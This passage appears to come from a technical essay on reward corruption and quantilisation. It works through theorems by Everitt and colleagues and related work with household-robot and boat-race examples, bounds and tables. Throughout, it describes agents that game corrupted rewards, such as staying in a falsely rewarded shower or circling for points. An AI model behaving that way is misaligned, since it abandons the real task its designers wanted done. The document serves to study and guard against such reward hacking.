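| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88, so anyone checking a sample would find the reward informative. Yet a maximiser always produces the third output, whose acceptability of 0.4 is below the unoptimised model's average of 0.74. An agent that drew only from outputs with a reward of at least 0.6, in proportion to their ordinary frequency, would produce the third output about 4 per cent of the time and have an average acceptability of 0.88.

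*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, for a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards, there is a high probability that optimising the proxy first increases the true reward and later reduces it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where this reversal does not happen. It represents optimisation as selecting only the options whose measured score exceeds some level, then raising that level. In this case, the measure stays informative throughout and the true goal rises to its maximum, so a maximiser would be the better choice. Quantilisation stops raising the level at δ, which helps only if the measure becomes misleading somewhere above δ.

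Everitt and colleagues similarly interpret Goodhart's law to mean that reward remains a good measure as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard. They prefer this to the literal reading, under which reward would be useless as soon as an agent tried to obtain it, defeating the purpose of reinforcement learning.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about very capable agents that pursue a fixed, misspecified goal. Under the conditions of their model, random behaviour is safe, catastrophe results from the agent's competence, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward could do enormous damage.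 Their remedy is to make the agent less capable, whereas quantilisation limits how an agent uses the capabilities it has.

### Why random actions are not enough

Many reinforcement learning algorithms include some randomness. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but at a small fixed rate it takes a random one. A softmax agent may take any action, but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values. Everitt and colleagues show in their Example 24 that neither method offers protection comparable to that of quantilisation.

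The example has two states and n > 2 actions. Action a₁ leads to the honest state s₁, where the true and observed rewards are both 1 − ε. Every other action leads to the corrupt state s₂, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. ε is the small difference in observed reward between the two states.

Both algorithms value a₂ to aₙ above a₁, because those actions lead to the higher observed reward. Even a completely random action would be a₁ only once in n times, and both algorithms choose it no more often than that. Their regret is therefore at least

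(1 − 1/n)(1 − ε)

With a hundred actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.89, while an informed agent would earn 0.9 per step. An ε-greedy agent that acts randomly 10 per cent of the time would visit s₁ about once every thousand steps. More randomness would barely help, because almost every random action leads to the corrupt state.

A quantilising agent with a threshold of at most 1/2 has both states in its candidate set and draws each with probability 1/2, however many actions lead to it. Its expected true reward and its regret are both (1 − ε)/2. With ε = 0.1, each is 0.45, and the regret is about half that of the other two agents. Any threshold up to 1 − ε would give the same result, but a threshold above that would exclude s₁ and leave only the corrupt state.

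The guarantee therefore depends on how the designers divide the environment into states. If the household robot treated ten positions in the shower as separate states, each with a false reward of 1, its candidate set at a threshold of 0.8 would grow from four states to thirteen, ten of them corrupt. The bound would still hold with q = 10, but the robot's chance of drawing useful work would fall from 3 in 4 to 3 in 13.

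## Setting the threshold

The household robot's guarantee of 0.6 depends on knowing that four states clear a threshold of 0.8. A designer who has to fix the threshold before the agent surveys its environment doesn't have that count, but Assumption 14 supplies a minimum of (1 − δ)|S|. Everitt and colleagues put this minimum into the bound δ(1 − q/|S^δ|). Since a = q/|S| is the largest possible share of corrupt states, the result is

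expected true reward per step ≥ δ(1 − a/(1 − δ))

The right-hand side depends only on a and the threshold, so a designer who knows a can choose the threshold that maximises it.

### The best guarantee

Let x = 1 − δ, the most observed reward the agent can give up if the best reading is 1. Multiplying out the bound gives

δ(1 − a/(1 − δ)) = 1 + a − (x + a/x)

The term a/x is the greatest possible chance of drawing a corrupt state. The product of x and a/x is always a, so reducing either one increases the other. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which here means x = √a. Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative of the bound with respect to δ is 1 − a/(1 − δ)², which is zero when 1 − δ = √a, positive at lower thresholds and negative at higher ones. The best threshold is therefore

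δ = 1 − √a

This threshold guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √a)², and so a time-averaged regret of at most 2√a − a. Everitt and colleagues prove this in Theorem 23, their main positive result for the simple quantilising agent.

At this threshold, the agent gives up at most √a of observed reward, and its chance of ending up in a corrupt state is at most √a. If 1 per cent of states are corrupt (a = 0.01), both limits are 0.1.

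| Share of corrupt states a | Threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.062 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Because of the square root, even rare corruption can cause large regret. If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the agent can lose almost a fifth of the achievable reward, and cutting the regret to a tenth requires reducing the corruption to roughly a hundredth. The quantilising agent still does much better than a maximiser in the worst case. In the environment of a million states with two corrupt ones, the maximiser's worst-case regret was 0.999999, while the quantilising agent's is at most about 0.003.

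The minimum number of candidates at the best threshold is √a × |S| = √(q|S|). With one corrupt state, that is ten candidates if there are a hundred states in total and a thousand if there are a million.

The guarantee in the last row of the table is weak. Under Assumption 14, the lowest true reward is at least 1/|S|, the second lowest at least 2/|S|, and so on, so the average over all states is more than 1/2. An agent that ignored its readings and picked a state at random would therefore have an expected true reward of more than 1/2, however many states were corrupt. The guarantee of Theorem 23 drops below 1/2 once a exceeds about 8.6 per cent. Above that level, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the quantilising agent to a random pick, though the agent may still do better, because the proof counts every honest candidate as worth only δ and every corrupt one as worth 0.

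### Corrupt states with low readings

One step in the derivation applies Assumption 14 to observed reward, although the assumption is a condition on true reward. A corrupt state with a true reward of 0.95 and an observed reward of 0.1 is excluded from the candidate set, which may then have fewer than (1 − δ)|S| members. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their result still holds.

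Suppose that N states have a true reward of at least δ, and that j of them are corrupt and have readings below δ. At least N − j candidates remain. At most q − j of them are corrupt, because j of the corrupt states are outside the set. The chance of a corrupt draw is then at most

(q − j)/(N − j) ≤ q/N, provided q ≤ N

Multiplying out reduces the inequality to jq ≤ jN, which is true whenever q ≤ N. With a hundred states, four of them corrupt, and a threshold of 0.8, N is at least 20, so the chance is at most 4/20, or 20 per cent. If two of the corrupt states drop out in this way, it is at most 2/18, or 11 per cent.

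### Counting the candidates

The formula δ = 1 − √a is less reliable when high rewards are scarce. In the plateau and sparse profiles, each with one corrupt state among a hundred, it gives a threshold of 0.9, which only the corrupt state meets.

An agent that has completed its survey knows the size of the candidate set at every threshold, so it can avoid this failure by calculating δ(1 − q/|S^δ|) for each threshold and using the one with the highest result. The chosen threshold is 0.83 on the plateau and 0.3 in the sparse profile, where the guarantee is only 0.15. The bound still holds when the agent chooses the threshold this way, because the argument for it applies to any threshold, provided the corruption is fixed before the draw.

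The survey can't reveal q, however, because corrupt readings look like any others. Everitt and colleagues leave open when an agent could adjust δ for itself as it interacts with the environment. Given their No Free Lunch theorem, any such method would still need some assumption about the corruption.

### Misjudging how much corruption there is

Suppose a designer believes that 1 per cent of states are corrupt and sets the threshold at 0.9, but the real share is 4 per cent. The guarantee is 0.9 × (1 − 0.04/0.1) = 0.54, which is 0.10 less than the right threshold would have given. Overestimating the corruption does less harm in this example. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.8 and the real share is 1 per cent, the guarantee is 0.76 instead of 0.81, a loss of 0.05.

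The loss relative to the best threshold is (x − √a)²/x. In both cases x differs from √a by 0.1, but the underestimate makes x half as large, which doubles the loss. A higher threshold also leaves less room for further error. At a threshold of 0.9, the guarantee disappears if a reaches 10 per cent, because every candidate might then be corrupt, whereas at 0.8 it disappears at 20 per cent.

Overestimating the share and underestimating it by the same factor lower the guarantee equally. If the real share is 4 per cent, a designer who believes it is 1 per cent sets a threshold of 0.9, one who believes it is 16 per cent sets a threshold of 0.6, and both get a guarantee of 0.54. But the lower threshold is likely to yield more reward than its guarantee, since most honest candidates have rewards above the threshold. If those rewards are spread evenly between the threshold and 1, and there are only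 as many candidates as Assumption 14 requires, the agent's expected reward is 0.72 with a threshold of 0.6 and 0.57 with a threshold of 0.9.

The same calculation suggests a slightly lower threshold even when the designer knows a. The average sacrifice in it is x/2 rather than x, so the threshold with the highest expected true reward is 1 − √(2a). For a = 4 per cent this is 0.72 instead of 0.8, though the expected true reward rises only from 0.72 to about 0.74. A designer who is unsure of a should risk setting the threshold too low rather than too high.

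### When to quantilise at all

Giving up observed reward for a worst-case guarantee is worthwhile only if something like the worst case is reasonably likely. Everitt and colleagues don't calculate how likely it has to be, but their bound allows a rough estimate. Let c be the probability that the option with the highest observed reward is corrupt. Suppose a maximiser gets 0 if that option is corrupt and 1 if it isn't, so on average it gets 1 − c.

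Write s for √a, and value the quantilising agent's candidates at the floor. If the top option is corrupt, assume that the corruption is as bad as the theorem allows, so the agent expects (1 − s)². If the top option is honest, assume that there is no corruption anywhere, so the agent gets 1 − s. Quantilising is better when

c(1 − s)² + (1 − c)(1 − s) > 1 − c

which simplifies to

c > s/(1 − s + s²)

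The break-even probability is about 3, 11, 24 and 67 per cent for the four rows of the table. The model is simple, and these figures depend on its assumptions. If the honest candidates' rewards are spread evenly above the threshold, the figure for a = 4 per cent falls from 24 to about 12 per cent. If the other corrupt states are present even when the top option is honest, it rises to 36 per cent.

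The probability c that the top option is corrupt can differ from a, the share of all states that are corrupt. When 1 per cent of states are corrupt, quantilising is worthwhile only if the top option is at least about eleven times as likely to be corrupt as an average state, and when 0.1 per cent are corrupt, about 33 times as likely. If corruption were random, c would equal a, which is well below the threshold. In the shower and boat race examples, c is close to 1.

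### Worst case and expected value

The threshold in Theorem 23 gives the best worst-case guarantee that the proof can provide. Carey states the worst-case aim as a max-min problem, in which the designer chooses the strategy with the highest minimum expected performance over all the errors the designer considers possible. A designer with reliable probabilities for the possible faults could instead maximise expected true reward, and might then choose a different threshold or none.

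Whether quantilising has the best guarantee depends on which errors in the reward are considered possible. Carey proves that it does when performance can fall arbitrarily far below the reward but exceed it only by a limited amount. When the limits are reversed, either maximising or imitating the demonstrations has the best guarantee.

If the designers know that faulty sensors can only read too low, a maximiser has a better guarantee than a quantilising agent. Under Assumption 14, at least one of the q + 1 states with the highest true rewards is not corrupt and has a true reward of at least 1 − a. The highest observed reward is therefore at least 1 − a, and the state that produced it has a true reward at least that high. With 4 per cent of states corrupt, the maximiser is guaranteed 0.96 and the quantilising agent 0.64.

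Worst-case and expected-value reasoning can also lead to the same rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The paper derives one formula for uncertain rewards from two starting points, a Bayesian one and a worst case over beliefs close to the agent's own. In its cautious form, if the agent's uncertainty about a reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the agent should treat the reward as

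μ − σ²/(2β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.25, an option with an estimated reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4 counts as 0.58. One with an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 0.78, so the agent prefers it.

This discount helps when the agent is more uncertain about the corrupt option than about the others. The shower sensor reads 1 on every visit, so an agent that estimated its uncertainty from the variation in the readings would apply no discount.

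### How far to optimise an imperfect objective

Recent theory supports stopping short of the maximum but doesn't provide another formula for where to stop. Marklund and colleagues start from a baseline distribution over policies, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. They then shift probability towards policies that score well on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. To do this, they multiply each policy's weight by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows the baseline, and as λ grows it gets closer to maximising the proxy.

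Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns proxies that carry very little information about the true reward. However small the amount allowed, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the baseline. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true worth. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find λ or guarantee that every proxy has a suitable one.

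Full optimisation requires far more information. Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a lower bound on the information a proxy must carry for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. This bound grows with the product of the information needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover so that at least one is likely to be attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and the paper relaxes this assumption only in a special case.

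In the three-output example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which uses the same exponential weighting, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to a peak of about 0.86 at a pressure of about 30, returns to its starting level at about 120, and then falls towards 0.4. A cut-off at a reward of 0.6 gives 0.88, slightly better than the best pressure. Finding either setting requires knowing the true acceptabilities, and developers who knew those wouldn't need a proxy.

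*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a proxy has to be before full optimisation is safe. Its simplest model has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and a proxy that is wrong about at most a fraction β of them. Cross et al. call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

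If no state has a true value of exactly 1, and the values are not all the same, a single error is enough. The proxy can assign 1 to the worst state and be correct everywhere else. Perfect states provide some protection, because the proxy must also be wrong about every one of them. If the true values include at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|

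where |X| is the number of states. With a hundred states, three of them perfect, four errors suffice. If the environment also satisfies Assumption 14, a quantilising agent facing the same four errors is guaranteed 0.64.

In a second model, where the states form a continuum, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist at any level of accuracy short of perfection. Such a proxy can match the true values almost everywhere but have a very thin spike at the worst point. They stress that the proof shows only that such proxies exist, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the accuracy requirement is strict. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. The break-even calculation requires the same missing information, since c is the probability that the top option is bad. Cross and colleagues suggest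 quantilising as one way to limit optimisation but don't analyse it.

### The luck of a single draw

Cross and colleagues illustrate their finite model with an agent that controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight has a true value of 0.9, turning one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. The proxy is correct except that it assigns the crash a value of 1, so a maximiser crashes the trains.

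One state in four is corrupt, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. The example falls slightly short of the condition on high rewards, but the states that meet the threshold are easy to count. There are three, including the crash, and a random draw from them has an average true value of about 0.53. Quantilising greatly improves the average true value, but the trains still crash one time in three.

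The guarantee covers only the average over the agent's single random draw. With 4 per cent of states corrupt and a threshold of 0.8, up to one household robot in five could end up staying in the shower and earning no true reward, while the rest earn at least 0.8. If one in five does fail and every uncorrupted state it could draw is worth exactly 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.32. A company with a thousand robots that draw separately can count on a result near the average. If it makes one draw and uses it for every robot, there is up to a one in five chance that they all fail.

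A scale from 0 to 1 also limits how bad a corrupt state can be. Suppose instead that a corrupt state has a true reward of −L, and that the number of candidates is still at least (1 − δ)|S|. The same calculation then gives a best threshold of

δ = 1 − √((1 + L)a)

With 0.1 per cent of states corrupt and L = 9, the threshold falls from 0.968 to 0.9, and the maximum chance of a corrupt draw falls from about 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Even a threshold of 0 can't guarantee a chance lower than the fraction of states that are corrupt, so quantilising is a poor defence when a single corrupt draw would be intolerable.

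### When the agent can check its readings

The agent doesn't need to give up observed reward if it can learn the true reward. Everitt and colleagues study this possibility using *decoupled* feedback, where the agent in each state receives a reward reading for a randomly selected state, which may be a different one. Corruption then depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the reading. A faulty sensor in the shower may garble what a robot learns while it is there, but doesn't affect what the robot learns about showering while it is in the kitchen.

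The smallest example has two states, of which at most one is corrupt, and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose that, from both states, the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The agent can be certain that these readings are right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only while in that state. It sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but can't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

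Theorem 19 extends this to larger environments, where one reading from a safe state, or a majority vote among readings from more than 2q states, is enough to determine each state's true reward. If ten of a thousand states are corrupt, readings from 21 different states are enough for each one. The expected learning time is finite, but the proof's upper bound is very loose. It is about 49 billion steps for a hundred states, four actions and an expected journey of at most three steps between any two states. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it has no reason to choose at random. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent's time-averaged regret falls to zero in the long run (Theorem 20), whereas it was close to 1 without such checks.

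Everitt and colleagues judge that two kinds of feedback could realistically meet the conditions. A person can evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, or the agent can learn values from stories, which it may hear in many places and can describe almost any state. Watching a person act is less reliable because each action reveals only the relative worth of states a few steps away. If the agent misperceives the person's actions in one state, and no other state provides evidence about that state's worth, the agent can settle there permanently.

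More viewpoints don't help if the source itself is wrong. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showering is useful work will give the same answer in every room, so a majority vote will give that answer too. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors need different assumptions, and note that quantilisation still applies to them.

Partial checking can still reduce the sacrifice. If designers find and remove three of the four corrupt states in an environment of a hundred, the corrupt fraction *a* falls from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. The guarantee then rises from 0.64 to about 0.81, if the remaining states still satisfy Assumption 14. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether quantilising has a stronger guarantee when the feedback almost meets the conditions of Theorem 19.

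## Choosing among policies instead of states

The threshold 1 − √a and its guarantee assume that the robot can stay in one state and keep collecting reward there. Few tasks allow this. For example, a robot that has finished baking a cake has to fetch ingredients before it can bake another. For such tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a second quantilising agent, which chooses among stationary policies, where the choice of action depends only on the current state.

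### Many routes to one error

Everitt and colleagues reject the obvious extension to policies, which is to estimate the average observed reward of every policy, keep those that reach a threshold, and draw one at random. Suppose a single corrupt state has a high observed reward, and there are many ways to reach and leave it. Each way is a separate policy, and they all score well because of the same false reading. Most of the policies in the draw then lead to the same corrupt state.

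An invented example shows how bad this can be. A household robot makes round trips from a charging dock, each taking three time steps. It can take any of twenty corridors to the shower and then return, or it can go to the kitchen, then the laundry room, and back. The shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The kitchen and the laundry room each have an observed and true reward of 0.45, and the dock and corridors have none. The only decision is which trip to make, so the robot has 21 policies.

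| Trip | Policies | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the shower | 20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Kitchen and laundry room | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.3, every policy is eligible. The robot draws the housework policy with probability 1/21, so its expected true reward is about 0.014. Only one of the 24 states is corrupt, but 95 per cent of the eligible policies depend on it.

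The same could happen in the boat race. If a million circling policies and ten thousand winning policies cleared the threshold, the agent would draw a winning policy about 1 per cent of the time. Having many winning policies therefore doesn't protect the agent if there are far more circling policies.

### Where a policy's reward comes from

To avoid this, the agent has to know which states each policy gets its reward from. Everitt and colleagues start from the *stationary distribution* d_π(s), the long-run share of time that policy π spends in state s. They assume the environment is *unichain*, meaning that a stationary policy's long-run time shares don't depend on the state it starts in. The invented house meets this condition because every trip returns to the dock.

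The *value contribution* of a state to a policy is its time share multiplied by its observed reward:

vc^π(s) = d_π(s) × R̂(s)

The contributions of all states add up to the policy's average observed reward. A set of states S_i is *δ-value supporting* for a policy π_i if every state in the set contributes at least δ/|S_i|.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that cycles through four states, spending a quarter of its time in each. The observed reward is 0 in s₁ and s₃ and 1 in s₂ and s₄, so the four states contribute 0, 1/4, 0 and 1/4 to an average observed reward of 1/2. The set {s₂, s₄} supports the policy at δ = 1/2 because each of its two states contributes 1/4, which is half of δ. On its own, s₂ would support the policy only up to δ = 1/4.

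Each state in a supporting set must contribute its own share, however much the others contribute. If the observed reward of s₄ fell to 0.2, the policy's average would be 0.3, but s₄ would contribute only 0.05, so the pair would support the policy only up to δ = 0.1. The state s₂ alone would still support it up to 0.25, but that higher threshold would depend entirely on one state, which might be corrupt.

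### The general quantilising agent

The general agent (Definition 27) takes a threshold δ and proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the average observed reward of every stationary policy and the contribution of each state.
2. It chooses a collection of sets of states that do not overlap, each of which supports some policy at level δ. If several collections are possible, it takes one that covers the most states. S^δ now stands for all the states covered. If there is no such collection, the agent stops and reports that δ is too high.
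3. It draws one state from S^δ, each with equal probability.
4. It follows the policy whose supporting set contains that state.

In the invented house, with δ = 0.3, the shower contributes 1/3 to each of the twenty policies that pass through it, so it could support any of them. But the sets of supporting states cannot overlap, so only one of these policies can enter the collection. The kitchen and the laundry room contribute 0.15 each and together support the housework policy. S^δ therefore has three states, and the robot does housework with probability 2/3. Its expected true reward is 0.2, fourteen times what it would get by drawing among all 21 policies.

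Because the agent draws a state first, a policy's probability is proportional to the size of its supporting set. Everitt and colleagues justify this weighting on the grounds that policies with larger supporting sets are less exposed to corruption. If only one state supports a policy, its guaranteed reward may come entirely from a false reading. With ten supporting states, each corrupt one removes only a tenth of that reward.

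When the agent can stay in any state, the general agent reduces to the simple one. Each supporting set is a single state with an observed reward of at least δ, and the matching policy goes there and stays. Such an environment is not unichain, because a policy of staying put everywhere keeps the agent in its starting state. The argument still works if the agent leaves such policies out, since only the policies in the collection must have definite time shares.

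### The guarantee for policies

Theorem 28 gives the general agent the same form of guarantee as the simple one. Its time-averaged regret is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|)

The proof starts with a single policy π_i. Each of its |S_i| supporting states contributes at least δ/|S_i| to the policy's average observed reward, which is therefore at least δ. If q_i of these states are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, the non-corrupt states still contribute at least δ(1 − q_i/|S_i|) to the average true reward.

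The agent follows π_i with probability |S_i|/|S^δ|. Multiplying this by the policy's guaranteed reward cancels |S_i|, and adding up over all the policies gives

expected true reward per step ≥ δ × (|S^δ| − Σq_i)/|S^δ|

Since the sets do not overlap, each corrupt state counts at most once in the sum of the q_i, so the sum is at most q. If the sets could overlap, the shower might count twenty times. Subtracting the guarantee from 1, as for the simple agent, gives the theorem.

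The probabilities also prevent an adversary from lowering the guarantee by choosing which supporting states to corrupt. Suppose δ is 0.5, one policy has eight supporting states, another has two, and two states are corrupt. If both corrupt states support the smaller policy, it may earn nothing, but the agent follows it only a fifth of the time, so the guarantee is 0.4. The guarantee is also 0.4 if both support the larger policy. If the agent gave the two policies equal probability, an adversary could reduce the guarantee to 0.25 by corrupting both states that support the smaller one.

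The theorem doesn't limit what happens outside the supporting sets. Two policies with separate supports may both pass through the same corrupt state. This can't break the guarantee as long as true reward is never negative, because the proof already counts that state as worth 0. But if passing through it did serious damage, every policy in the collection could do that damage, and choosing among them at random would give no protection.

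### Time spent travelling

Everitt and colleagues warn that the bound may be much weaker than the one for the simple agent. An agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends little time in any of them, so each state contributes less. If the robot spends nineteen steps travelling for every step in a rewarding state, no policy can average more than 0.05. No set then supports a policy at a δ above 0.05, so the theorem can't guarantee a regret below 0.95.

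Much of this apparent regret comes from comparing the agent with one that earns 1 at every step, even though an informed agent would have to travel too. If V is the most true reward per step that any policy can earn, the same proof shows that the regret is at most V − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|). In the invented house, V is 0.3, so this bound is 0.1, whereas Theorem 28 gives 0.8.

Travel also makes the formula for the best threshold useless. With one corrupt state among 24, it gives a δ of about 0.80, and at that threshold the general agent finds no supporting sets and stops. A designer would have to repeat step 2 at different thresholds and compare the guarantees. In the house, the best threshold is 0.3, because any higher threshold leaves only the shower or nothing.

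Everitt and colleagues defend the theorem by pointing out that even a weak bound keeps regret away from 1, a guarantee the maximiser lacks. The bound does this only if S^δ contains more than q states for some positive δ. No such δ exists if only the corrupt states have positive observed reward.

### How the designers divide the world into states

Splitting the shower into ten states reduced the simple agent's chance of doing useful work, and the general agent has the same problem even when the supporting sets are kept separate. Separate sets stop twenty policies from sharing one shower state, but they don't help if the description contains twenty shower states.

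Such duplicates can arise from an ordinary modelling choice. Everitt and colleagues let reward depend only on the current state. They say this makes little formal difference, because a larger state set can represent rewards that also depend on the previous state and action. But enlarging the set can matter a great deal for a quantilising agent.

Suppose the designers of the invented house include the robot's previous location in each state. The shower becomes twenty states, one for each corridor, all with a false reward of 1. The kitchen and the laundry room remain one state each, because each has only one way in. All twenty shower policies now have separate supports, so S^δ grows to 22 states and the chance of housework falls from 2/3 to 1/11. The expected true reward drops from 0.2 to about 0.027, although the house and the robot's options have not changed.

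Describing the states differently can make the robot look safer. If the designers keep one shower state but distinguish ten kinds of cake and ten kinds of laundry, all equally frequent, the housework policy has twenty supporting states. Each contributes 0.015, just enough to count, and the chance of housework rises to 20/21.

Theorem 28 holds under all these descriptions, because q changes along with the states. In the version with twenty shower states, q is 20 and the guarantee falls accordingly. But the designer has to judge whether q is small without knowing where the faults are. Counting a short circuit once, however many states it affects, would make more sense, but this requires knowing which states share a fault. Another option is to weight states by how often trusted behaviour reaches them instead of counting them equally.

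The boat race would be hard to describe well. A detailed description would include the boat's exact position and speed, so two slightly different circles around the lagoon could hit the same targets in different states. The agent could then admit both. Merging these states into one would remove the duplicates, but designers would have little reason to do so unless they already suspected a problem with the lagoon.

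### Practical limits and later methods

Everitt and colleagues present the general agent for theoretical purposes only. They consider it impractical because step 1 needs extreme amounts of data and memory and step 2 is too hard to compute. Even with 25 states and five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 300 million billion) policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The agent would have to estimate the long-run share of time each policy spends in each state before it could start searching for a collection.

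The theory also requires a finite number of states, corruption that the agent can't influence, and an accurate signal about which state the agent is in. If a faulty sensor indicated that the robot was in the kitchen when it was in the shower, its contributions and supporting sets would also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues leave relaxing these three restrictions and finding an efficient version to future research.

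No published system appears to implement the general agent with its value supports. Carey built quantilisers that choose among whole policies, but they rely on human demonstrations.

The closest practical counterpart to step 2 comes from research on finding varied solutions to a task. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) train a set of policies to behave as differently as possible while each earns at least a share α of the best observed reward. Training puts more weight on reward when a policy falls below this level, and more weight on being different when it is above. A simulated walker rewarded for standing learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread and while stamping.

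The share α plays much the same role as δ. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) observes that a smaller α generally admits more policies and allows more variety. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) measures variety by differences in long-run time shares, which value support also uses.

These methods don't address corrupt reward, and policies that go to different places may still get their reward from the same place. Two shower policies in the invented house count as different because they use different corridors for a third of their time. Selecting ten of the 21 policies by DOMiNO's main measure of variety, applied to time shares, would give the housework policy and nine shower policies. DOMiNO also trains the first policy in each set on observed reward alone, which makes it a maximiser.

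Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use time shares to protect true reward directly. Their method maximises observed reward minus a penalty for spending time in ways that a chosen base policy rarely does. Instead of limiting the number of corrupt states, they assume that observed and true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the base policy's behaviour. If a new policy raises observed reward by g standard deviations, and the base policy sometimes does everything the new policy does, then true reward rises by at least

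(1/r)(g − √((1 − r²)χ²))

standard deviations. Here χ² measures how far the new policy's time shares depart from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.5. A negative result would mean that the policy might do worse than the base policy.

One experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues closely resembles the shower. A robot has to water tomatoes in a small grid world, but it also gets observed reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and a policy trained without a penalty earned 2.35. A χ² penalty on the time shares of states and actions raised the true reward to 9.17, while a similar penalty on the choice of actions alone raised it only to 6.24. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that in longer tasks a small change in actions can lead the agent to very different states.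 Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Designers could not identify that strength this way without access to the true reward.

Splitting the shower into more states doesn't change this penalty, as long as both policies divide their time among the new states in the same proportions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a max-min version and estimates the time shares by counting visits in sampled runs when states and actions are discrete. Neither method is a quantiliser, because both optimise a single policy instead of drawing one at random from those that meet a threshold. Both need a base policy whose behaviour is worth staying close to.

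## Sampling from trusted behaviour and the bound on hidden cost

Taylor's quantiliser also requires trusted behaviour, but it samples from that behaviour instead of penalising departures from it. The designers supply a base distribution D, which gives each option a probability, such as how often a person would choose it. The quantiliser ranks the options by observed reward and samples from the top share p of D, keeping the relative frequencies of the options within that share. When p = 1, the agent imitates D. As p shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing the option in D with the highest observed reward.

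Suppose people have operated the household robot by remote control for some months. They mostly left it in the hall or had it dust, and occasionally parked it in the shower. The table shows how often the robot would choose each activity at three values of p. As before, only the shower's observed reward is false.

| Activity | Observed reward | Under D | p = 0.3 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
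| Shower | 1.0 | 1% | 3.3% | 5% | 100% |
| Baking | 0.9 | 9% | 30% | 45% | 0 |
| Laundry | 0.85 | 20% | 66.7% | 50% | 0 |
| Dusting | 0.8 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing in the hall | 0.3 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Expected observed reward* | | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| *Expected true reward* | | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0 |

At p = 0.2, the cut-off falls partway through laundry. Showering and baking make up 10 per cent of D, so only half of laundry's 20 per cent is eligible, and laundry is chosen with probability one half. If several options tie at the cut-off, Carey puts them in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.

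### Why hidden cost grows by at most 1/p

Hidden cost is harm that the observed reward does not measure. It is never negative, and k is its average under D. In the example, showering has a hidden cost of 1 and everything else has none, so k is 0.01.

Taylor's first theorem rests on the fact that no option becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was under D. There are three cases:

- An option above the cut-off has probability D(a)/p, exactly 1/p times its original probability.
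- An option below the cut-off has probability 0.
- The option at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. Together with the options above it, it makes up at least a share p of D, so their probabilities divided by p add up to at least 1. The remainder is therefore at most D(a)/p.

Writing Q(a) for the quantiliser's probability of choosing option a, and c(a) for that option's hidden cost,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/p) Σ D(a)c(a) = k/p

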